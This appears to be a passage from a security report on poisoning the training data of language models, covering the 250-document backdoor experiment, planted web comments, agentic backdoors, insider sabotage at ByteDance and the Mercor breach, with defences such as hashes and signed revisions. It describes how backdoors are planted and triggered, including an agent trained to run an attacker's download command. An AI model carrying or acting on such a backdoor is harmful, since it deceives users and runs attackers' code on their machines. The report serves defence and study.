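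Even a successful attack on Wikipedia would reach only a small part of a modern training set. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. An attack that poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect about 0.004% of the dataset's documents. Models for other languages may be more exposed. Of the 35 other language editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

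### The 250-document experiment

Whether 0.004% of a dataset is enough depends on how the amount of poison an attacker needs grows with the size of the dataset. Researchers had usually expressed that amount as a percentage. In *Mithridates*, for instance, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured a model's resistance to backdoors as the smallest percentage of poisoned data at which the backdoor suddenly starts to work. They also assumed that an attacker's costs rise roughly in line with the amount of data compromised. Together, these ideas are reassuring for large developers, because adding clean data raises the attacker's costs.

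In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

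The backdoor made a model write normally until it met a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The test had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so it is high for gibberish. The researchers counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

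The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the model had been trained on in between.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 260 billion for the largest (13 billion parameters). The last column of the table shows how many 1,680-token documents would make up 0.1% of the data, the share that *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had assumed an attacker could control.

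| Model | Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Moving from the smaller model to the larger one multiplies the attacker's work by almost 22 if the attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, but adds no work if it needs a fixed number of documents. In the second case, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more text, and a bigger crawl even helps the attacker by taking in more places where someone could plant a document.

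In its account of the experiment, Anthropic plays down how much this helps attackers. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting any particular document into a training set, rather than the number of documents, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. That is a fair point about an attacker with a guaranteed page, such as the owner of an expired domain on a popular list. But the number still matters to an attacker who posts text across the web and hopes some of it is collected, because it determines how much they have to post.

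The experiment has other limits. Gibberish output is a nuisance rather than a serious harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not check whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a base model into an assistant. In a related test, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

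### From a planted comment to a finished model

Two studies from 2026 examine whether planted text gets into a training set and whether its effect lasts, two questions the 250-document experiment left out.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considers an attacker who posts automated comments across the web. Its HalfLife method multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

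For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced the comments in archived copies with their own text, which avoided spamming real sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacements, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%.

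At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with one would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted the comments. Many might not, and an archived page doesn't show whether the site has spam protection. Advertising turned out to be useless because the plain text that crawlers extract doesn't include the content of automatically placed ads.

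The study uses 250 pages as its example of a sufficient number, but that number comes from the gibberish experiment, which tested a different attack. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so one on each of 250 pages would total about a thirtieth of the poisoned text in that experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the study's tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as one brand being better than another.

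Those claims are much closer to the Norvane case, and their effect on finished models was small. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest base model preferred the attacker's side 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean conversations, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. Even when planted text without question-and-answer labels made up 0.1% of the tokens, it gave the attacker's side no advantage in the largest model after fine-tuning. The averages cover three pairs of rivals with 20 test items each, so a gap of two points may well be noise. For Pellard, which fine-tunes its model on purchased conversations, this suggests that planted reviews alone would do little. The results are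 less reassuring for the narrower set of shopping pages on which Pellard continues pretraining, because the same number of reviews would make up a larger share of that set.

A more dangerous behaviour survived further training better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. In one version, the trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of punctuation. The poisoned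 models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

That dose is 100 million tokens, over 200 times what the gibberish experiment used. The researchers also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare string, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the gibberish experiment's 420,000. The agent then obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and the rate was only 0.8% in another run with twenty times as much poison, so neither figure is precise. Still, the harmful behaviour survived all the later training, though it rarely appeared. That might be enough for an attacker whose trigger will reach thousands of machines.

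The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Larger models kept proportionally less of the brand preference after fine-tuning but more of the malicious command. The form of the planted text may explain part of the difference. The brand claims were written as questions with answers. The command backdoor worked far better when documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations (92.7% against 3.2%, with the folder path as trigger). Such prose would also be harder to detect with filters.

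Neither study kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text, so neither confirms nor refutes the constant count. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) is more relevant because it studies gibberish and language-switching poison in models of four sizes. But its scaling results describe how well poisoned models predict clean text, and a backdoor attacker wants to leave that ability unchanged.

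### Effects on training and on live search

Someone who publishes many web pages aimed at AI systems can influence them without poisoning their training data, because many assistants search the web while answering. If Pellard's assistant did so, the Norvane's maker could publish a page in the morning and see the assistant quote it that afternoon. The influence would end when the page disappeared or the search engine stopped listing it. Influencing a model through training takes far longer, because the page must first be crawled and then used in a training run, but the effect outlasts the page and passes to anyone who builds on the model.

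In both cases, the customer sees an assistant that recommends the Norvane. An investigator can tell them apart by switching off search and asking again. If the recommendation persists, the investigator can try a model whose training data ended before the campaign began. A recommendation that needs no search and appears only in later models is evidence of an effect on training, although those models might have learned it from honest customers who liked the product. Reports that a chatbot has repeated a campaign's claims don't establish poisoning unless someone has made checks like these.

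An attacker can also combine data poisoning with live search. Anthropic suggests that somebody could place a backdoor's trigger on certain websites, so that a model already poisoned with that backdoor breaks down whenever it retrieves a page from them.

When researchers last looked systematically, they found little public evidence of real attacks on training data. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. In the smaller dataset, CC3M, they found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and set to answer every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand domains, and about 175 million images in the dataset had changed, so a careful attacker could have gone unnoticed among the innocent changes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that no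 backdoor attack on a model in commercial use was publicly known.

### Hash checks, delayed snapshots and agreement across sites

A hash check is the direct defence against split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image alongside its address, and the downloader discards any file whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the most widely used download tool. However, three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes. Published hashes also don't help unless someone checks them. Two collections of face images had hashes before the warning, but most of the popular download scripts for those collections didn't check them.

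The hash check can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard more than 60% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft a poisoned image that has the expected hash. No hash helps with text that Pellard crawls for itself, because nobody has an earlier trusted copy to compare it with.

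Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying its articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues calculate the share of articles this would protect as 1 − (average time to revert ÷ length of the snapshot). With an average revert time of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, about nine articles in ten would be protected, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. The average is much longer than the typical five minutes because some edits go unnoticed for a very long time.

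Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The researchers notified Wikipedia, which acknowledged the weakness. Delay helps least with neglected articles and small language editions that have few editors. It does nothing about an edit that looks right to everyone who reads it, such as a sentence praising the Norvane's suction, which might stay up for years.

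The open web has no editors and no trusted first copy, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. Buying that many domains would be expensive, but posting comments on that many sites might not be, and if the rule counted sites regardless of who wrote the text, comments planted on a thousand sites would count as a thousand independent sources. The rule would also discard true information that only one site has published. It works even less well for opinions, because honest reviewers disagree, while a company's press release appears on many sites in the same words.

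A developer could instead treat comments differently from the rest of a page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes removing comments during text extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or comparing successive crawls to find new text. A general-purpose developer might lose little by dropping comments. Pellard wants customers' opinions, so it would have to keep reviews and could at most prefer sites that verify purchases.

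### The completed card

The card below describes the expired-domain version of the Norvane attack.

| Field | External attacker |
|---|---|
| Actor | The Norvane's maker, which wants recommendations and has no login at Pellard and no contract with Pellard or its suppliers |
| Access | Pages on one lapsed domain that a public list of product reviews still includes; the maker's right to change them comes from buying the domain |
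| Knowledge | The published list and which of its domains are for sale; nothing about Pellard's filters, its sampling or the date of training |
| Cost | From tens of dollars to about $1,000 a year for domains, plus the time to write plausible reviews |
| Steps | The maker buys the domain and replaces its reviews; Pellard downloads the listed pages; some of the text passes the filters and Pellard trains on it; if the preference survives fine-tuning, the assistant steers shoppers to a worse vacuum cleaner |
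| Trace | A change in the domain's registration after the list came out, and pages that no longer match the versions the list's compilers saw |
| Control | A hash for every page on the list, which Pellard checks at download; it rejects pages that don't match, including those that changed for innocent reasons |

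## The malicious insider: changing data from inside the developer

The Norvane's maker has to guess when Pellard will crawl the web and which reviews will survive its filters. An engineer at Pellard can look up both, or edit the data after the filters have run. The malicious insider may be an employee, an intern or an on-site contractor who uses Pellard's own logins. An annotator on the labelling platform is also an insider, but at a supplier, so Pellard can't directly see what they do.

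The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise anyone who acquires training data to secure it against insider threats from the moment it arrives. To follow that advice, Pellard has to know what each insider can do, because few of its staff have the same access.

### What four jobs allow

The table lists four jobs with write access or something close to it. The last column matters because an insider may be able to change the evidence as well as the data.

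| Job | What the person can change | Records the same person can often alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Text and labels in storage, and the scripts that clean them | The dataset's change notes, and any hashes stored beside the files |
| Filter author | Which items stay in the training set | The filter's own counts of what it removed and why |
| Researcher who launches training | Which version of the data a run uses, how often each source appears in it, and the training code | The run's settings file and its training log |
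| Administrator | Any file, and who may open it | The login and access logs on the machines they run |

A data engineer can directly add thirty conversations about the Norvane. If Pellard keeps each file's hash in the same folder as the file, the engineer can replace the hash too, and the file will pass the next check.

An insider who writes data filters can only remove text, but this can still change what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pellard has crawled 1,000 reviews of the Norvane vacuum, of which 600 are favourable. The battery often fails, so most unhappy owners mention a warranty claim. The insider adds a rule that drops reviews mentioning warranties, on the grounds that they are about customer service. The rule removes 300 unfavourable reviews and 30 favourable ones, which raises the favourable share from 60% to 85%. All the remaining reviews are genuine, and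 a log of edits to individual items would be empty.

A researcher can leave the official dataset unchanged and point one training run at an altered copy. An administrator can do the same and may also be able to delete the record of their login.

### Disgruntled, recruited and planted insiders

A disgruntled insider has a grievance against the employer or a colleague. Visible damage may satisfy this person, so they may not mind if training fails. A recruited insider took the job honestly and later agreed to work for someone else, for money or under pressure. If the Norvane's maker bribes a Pellard engineer, it wants the training run to succeed, because a shopping assistant that doesn't work can't help sell the company's vacuum cleaners. A planted insider takes the job to get access. This person has no grievance for a manager to notice and can spend months doing good work before changing anything.

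These differences affect which warning signs are useful. A manager might notice a quarrel over resources and temporarily restrict someone's access. A bribed or planted employee may show no such sign, so Pellard has to rely on controls that apply to everyone.

An outsider who uses an engineer's stolen password is still an external attacker, but the access log shows the engineer's name. To avoid accusing the wrong person, investigators need other evidence, such as which device connected and whether the engineer was at work. The outsider also lacks some of the engineer's knowledge and may have to search through folders that the engineer would open directly.

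### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider interfering with model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024 it dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The intern, Tian Keyu, worked in the advertising technology team. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its online operations or other commercial projects, and said that a rumour of more than 8,000 affected graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train models) was exaggerated.

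Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. Former colleagues then published a long statement listing five people involved, including lead authors on the two projects it describes as targets. TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares these accounts with ByteDance's internal notice of November 2024.

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days, some five times in all | March to the end of July 2024 |
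| Target | A research project's training jobs | One other intern's programs | LlamaGen, an image generator, and Goku, a video generator |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or stalled jobs | Changes to shared training software and a helper model, stopped jobs, and a hidden way to log in |
| Motive | Anger over how the team shared resources | Anger at an intern who was stopping colleagues' jobs | Competition for computing power |

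Tian admits that he broke the rules but rejects the word "poisoning", and says he never touched anyone else's experiments. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that the colleagues' statement is one side's account and that Tian had not publicly responded to its technical details.

ByteDance sued Tian in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said it had first left the matter to Tian's university, but that he kept denying the act, blamed another intern and went to the police (廖, 2024, *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉*). Tian denies blaming anyone and says he went to the police to find out who had written the online posts about him.

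The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The finding of breach doesn't settle what Tian changed, because it is consistent with both his limited admission and his colleagues' much longer list.

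### Whether anyone changed the data

The allegations against Tian in these accounts mainly concern code and running programs. None of them involves changing an image, video, caption or label, so this is a case of training sabotage rather than data poisoning. However, two of the alleged changes come close to the data.

One allegation concerns LlamaGen, which learned to draw pictures from captions. A helper model first turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the image generator trained on those numbers. TMTPost reports an allegation that Tian mixed random noise into the helper model, while Huxiu says the noise went into the stored numbers. If Huxiu is right, Tian altered material that the generator trained on, though this made training fail rather than teaching the model anything in particular. Both outlets say the trouble stopped when LlamaGen's lead author downloaded a fresh copy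 of the helper model. That fits TMTPost's version slightly better, but Huxiu adds that the lead author also cleared the stored files, so we can't tell from the repair which version is right.

The other change was to the software that tells each machine which examples to read and in what order. Normally, the order looks random but engineers can reproduce it exactly. The colleagues say the altered version produced a different order every time, and Huxiu reports that the model was trained on some examples dozens of times and on others never. The stored dataset would have been intact, so a hash check on it would have passed. A developer who wants to know what a model learned from therefore needs a record of what the training run actually read.

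### How colleagues found the changes

The colleagues say that Goku's training at first broke down every day or two and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. They had many innocent explanations to check, because large training systems often fail without sabotage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) says GPU errors, invalid numbers and stalled jobs are common at this scale.

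On 30 July, a team member noticed strange code in the training software on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter that day. The next day, another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder, and the team began matching them to months of failures.

*Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a report by accusers who objected to a prize for Tian's research, says that he made the changes inside containers, which are packaged copies of a working environment. The team's version-control system recorded edits to its own code but not to the software installed in those containers, so it missed the changes. The accusers also say that his scripts restored each altered file's original date and ownership. If so, he could falsify those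 details but left the login records in place.

He also attended the meetings where colleagues discussed the failures, and both sets of accusers say he adjusted the code in response to what he heard. An external attacker would rarely be able to follow the investigation this closely.

Tian's admission shows that a junior member of staff could interfere with a colleague's training jobs. If the colleagues are right, the sabotage ruined training almost daily and still went unexplained for months. An engineer who instead added thirty plausible conversations to the training data would cause no failures, so nobody would have a reason to search. But Tian's case is no evidence that such an engineer could plant a preference or a backdoor that survives in the finished model.

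### Why the known cases involve theft and damage

Two other insider cases have ended in criminal convictions. In one, a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages of confidential material about AI, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. In the terms used for Pellard, Ding's theft was a confidentiality breach.

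The second case involved training data, but the insider deleted it. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer at a Beijing company, surnamed Wang, whose team had moved to new servers and given up its right to use the old ones. His old password still worked, and in September 2024 he logged in and started deleting another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after the company had lost 89 terabytes, including training material the department had built up over years. Prosecutors concluded he wanted space for an acquaintance's model, while he said he thought the files were no longer useful. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

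None of the three cases is a documented instance of an insider altering training examples to change what a model learns. Such cases may be rare. An insider who wants money can sell documents instead of waiting for a training run and hoping the attack works, and an angry one can do damage faster by deleting files. Few people have write access to training data, and anyone who misuses it risks their career and possibly prison.

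Poor detection would also explain the gap. Stolen documents may turn up at a competitor, and deleted files stop people working, but a model with a slight preference for one vacuum cleaner still answers questions, so the tampering is harder to notice. ByteDance dismissed 114 employees for serious misconduct in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITHome's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026). The cases it describes are mostly leaks, along with false posts on social media, and none involves tampering with data. Staff may not be tampering with data, or the company may be unable to catch them.

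Companies also have little reason to announce what they find. ByteDance made its first public statement about Tian about two months after dismissing him, when rumours were already circulating. The number of publicly known cases is roughly:

known cases = real cases × P(company detects it) × P(case becomes public)

As an invented example, suppose that 50 insiders have tampered with training data, that companies detect 5% of such cases, and that one in five detected cases becomes public. The expected number of public cases is then 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5, with about a 60% chance of none. If no insider had tampered with data, there would also be no public cases. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that insiders don't do this. Developers could provide better evidence by comparing their training sets with earlier trusted copies and publishing how many changes they couldn't explain.

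### Insiders and outsiders compared

An insider's main advantage is knowledge. A data engineer knows which checks Pellard runs, when training starts and which parts of the data nobody reads, while an outsider mostly has to guess. But insiders don't all know the same things. The engineer may not know how often each source will appear in the final run, because the researcher decides that.

Each poisoned item has the same effect on a model whether an insider or an outsider adds it, so an insider repeating the gibberish experiment would still need about 250 documents. But an engineer could put exactly 250 documents into storage, whereas a stranger posting comments would have to try thousands of pages to get that many in. The engineer can also choose a smaller dataset to poison. Thirty conversations would be a negligible share of Pellard's scraped text, but they would make up 1% of a fine-tuning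 set of 3,000.

Insiders are easier to trace than outsiders once someone has found the change. An outsider may use a throwaway account or a domain bought under a false name, whereas an engineer normally logs in as themselves. According to the colleagues, the team took months to find the altered code but had a suspect on the day it was found. Pellard would therefore gain more from noticing changes sooner than from getting better at identifying culprits.

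### Signed revisions and append-only records

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that developers cryptographically sign the original data and that whoever makes a later revision signs it too. To sign a revision, the editor's software combines a hash of the new text with the editor's private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the text has not changed since. Unlike a name typed into a spreadsheet, the signature is very hard for a colleague to forge without the private key.

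Signatures don't stop someone from deleting an entry, so the agencies also recommend an append-only record, where people can add entries but not remove them. One common design stores a hash of each entry in the next one. If an engineer rewrites entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so the change can be detected. An administrator who controls the whole record could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. Pellard can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control, such as its auditor.

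Under this guidance, a permanent edit creates a new entry and leaves the old version in place. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer abandons the run and audits the data. The agencies accept that developers may sometimes need to delete old material, which makes a strictly append-only record hard to maintain. Pellard could still keep an entry showing who deleted an item and when.

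Suppose one of Pellard's purchased conversations contains the sentence "The Norvane is heavy, so it may be awkward on stairs." A data engineer changes it to "The Norvane is light enough for most stairs" and gives the reason as "updated for this year's model". The engineer signs the change, and the record stores both versions with the time. The edit passes every technical check. Pellard can tell from the record whose key signed the edit, what the sentence used to be, and that nobody has altered it since.

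The record doesn't show whether the new model is lighter, so someone has to look up its weight. Even if the claim is true, the engineer may have updated the Norvane's entry and left its rivals' outdated faults in place. Sorting the log by editor and product can help check for this, much as Pellard could count a vendor's brand mentions by writer.

### Two-person approval and separation of duties

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second person accepts it. This suits the stairs example better than a signature alone, because the second person can ask where the new weight came from. A bribed engineer would have to fool that person or recruit them too.

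Approval works less well when a script changes thousands of items at once. The reviewer can read the script and a random sample of the results, but the sample may miss a small number of bad items, and the reviewer may not recognise one that it includes. If an engineer slips 30 bad conversations into a fine-tuning set of 3,000, a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If the 30 are among 100,000, a sample of 500 has only about a 14% chance.

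Separation of duties divides the work so that no single person can make a change, approve it and alter the record of it. At Pellard, data engineers would propose edits, and researchers could train only on approved versions. Someone other than the filter's author would compare the data before and after filtering, which might expose the warranty rule. Administrators would run the machines, and another team would keep the login records.

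These rules slow research down, and researchers often need to try a new mixture of data within hours. Pellard could let them experiment freely on copies of the data and require approval only for models that customers will use. A company with six engineers may also struggle to find an independent reviewer, since the same few people write and check everything. In that case, keeping the logs with an outside provider is probably the easiest part to adopt.

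The ByteDance allegations are a reason to extend the same controls to software, because approving every dataset edit would not have covered altered training software inside a container. Before each important run, Pellard could build a fresh container from an approved copy and compare the installed software's hashes with those of the copy.

### The completed card

For Pellard, the bribed data engineer is the most useful insider to put on the card, because this person wants training to succeed.

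| Field | Malicious insider |
|---|---|
| Actor | A data engineer at Pellard whom the Norvane's maker pays to promote it |
| Access | Edits to the purchased conversations in Pellard's storage, as part of the engineer's job |
| Knowledge | The data, the cleaning scripts, the checks and the training schedule; little about the final mixture of sources |
| Cost | A bribe and a few hours of work, plus the engineer's risk of dismissal and prosecution |
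| Steps | The engineer rewrites about thirty conversations after the delivery checks; Pellard trains on them; if the preference takes hold, the assistant steers shoppers to a worse vacuum cleaner |
| Trace | Signed revisions and login records, if Pellard keeps them where the engineer can't change them; differences from the vendor's original file |
| Control | Approval by a second person before an edit takes effect, with a regular count of edits by editor and product |

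## The compromised data vendor: the Mercor breach of 2026

If a Pellard engineer rewrites thirty purchased conversations, Pellard can find the changes by comparing its files with the ones the vendor delivered. It can't find changes made before delivery this way, because the delivered files already contain the praise for the Norvane and Pellard has never seen an earlier version.

Vendors are attractive targets because a small amount of their data can greatly change a model. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. In September 2026 it published a guide to improving a model with 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.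 The figures deserve some caution because Mercor was promoting its own product. But if fewer than 2,000 good tasks can improve a model that much, an attacker would probably rather reach a vendor's files than post thousands of comments on the web.

### An intruder, a cheat or a conflict of interest

A data vendor can be compromised in four ways. An intruder may get into an honest vendor's systems, the vendor itself may cheat, someone on its staff may cheat, or its owners or other customers may give it a reason to serve Pellard badly.

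Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told staff that an employee had embezzled company funds and been fired, Forbes reports. Forbes identified the employee as the lead manager on the account of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to former employees, he signed up his father and brother as experts and paid them bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The allegation is that he took money from Mercor, not that he altered data. Still, a manager who can pass off relatives as experts could presumably also bring in a writer paid by the Norvane's maker.

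A vendor with a conflict of interest can skew training data without a break-in or a bribe. Suppose Pellard's vendor also writes advertisements for the maker of the Norvane. To please that client, the vendor tells its retail experts to use the Norvane whenever a sample conversation needs a vacuum cleaner. The experts follow this instruction in good faith, and the vendor's contract with Pellard may not forbid this.

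Pellard can expect different amounts of help from the vendor in each case. A vendor that has been breached has good reason to investigate and share its logs, though it may fear losing customers. A cheating vendor may falsify its logs. A vendor with a conflict of interest can hand over complete and accurate records, and Pellard may still find no evidence that it broke a rule.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

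The 2026 breach at Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. LiteLLM lets a program communicate with more than 100 language models in the same way. It gets nearly 95 million downloads a month, mostly from automatic installations, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. These downloads come from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

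At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, attackers published a tampered version of LiteLLM on PyPI, and a second soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing its releases.

The tampered versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other login secrets from any machine that installed them, and sent these to the attackers. In a security alert, NHS Digital (2026) warned that the malicious code ran whenever someone started Python in the affected environment, even if their program didn't use LiteLLM. The code could also survive a restart.

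LiteLLM says these versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. At the library's average rate, people would download it about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and about 390,000 times in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions, so neither figure is a count of victims.

FutureSearch says it was the first to report the tampering to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that by 13:03 UTC, someone using the owner's account had closed the public warning on LiteLLM's project page as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts were filling the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts. An intruder with a maintainer's login can, like an insider,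 interfere with the warnings as well as the product.

Mercor was one of the companies affected. ThreatCluster's *Mercor Cyberattack Linked to LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* attributes the attackers' first access to a stolen login for Tailscale, which links a company's machines in a private network. In the statements that news outlets quote, Mercor does not confirm this or explain how the attackers moved from LiteLLM into its own systems.

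Under the classification used for Pellard, the attack on LiteLLM is an upstream case, and any attack on Mercor's customers through Mercor's data would be a vendor case.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

On 30 March, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the group allegedly offered a non-exclusive copy for $1 million, and notes that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. By the next day, Mercor had acknowledged the breach. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes Mercor as the first organisation to admit publicly that the campaign had affected it.

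Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* says researchers believe TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. That would explain how logins stolen by one group led to a ransom demand from another.

The table separates Mercor's admissions from everyone else's claims.

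| Question | Answer | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone break into Mercor? | Yes, in connection with the tampered LiteLLM versions | Mercor |
| How much did they take? | 4 terabytes in most reports, "hundreds of gigabytes" in one | Lapsus$ only |
| Did that include source code? | Yes, 939 gigabytes | Lapsus$ only |
| Did it include messages and videos of contractors? | Lapsus$ posted samples that appear to contain both | Lapsus$; Mercor had not confirmed that they were authentic |
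| Did the intruders reach customers' datasets or details of their projects? | Possibly | Fortune, as Biometric Update reports; Mercor did not comment |
| Did they take Social Security numbers? | They may have | Contractors' lawsuits |
| Did they alter training data? | The reports describe theft and do not allege alteration | Nobody in these accounts |

The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gives the lower figure for the stolen data. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

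The size of the theft is a poor guide to how much training data it included. 30,000 conversations averaging 5,000 characters each would take up about 150 megabytes, less than 0.004% of 4 terabytes. The stolen data could include every conversation a customer had ordered, or consist almost entirely of code and video. Kannegieter also says it is unclear how much annotated data the breach exposed.

### Meta's pause, the lawsuits and the rest of 2026

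Meta, a Mercor customer, paused all its work with the company within days while it investigated. Kannegieter says the reported concern was that the thieves might have learned how developers build their models. A competitor that obtained the instructions and scoring rules a buyer gave the vendor could learn what the buyer is trying to improve.

Futurism reports that by April contractors had filed five lawsuits accusing Mercor of breaking privacy and consumer-protection laws. Before the breach, Mercor was already facing three employment class actions over its use of independent contractors. The new suits could establish whether Mercor was careless with personal records, but not necessarily who could edit training data, which the contractors have little reason to ask about.

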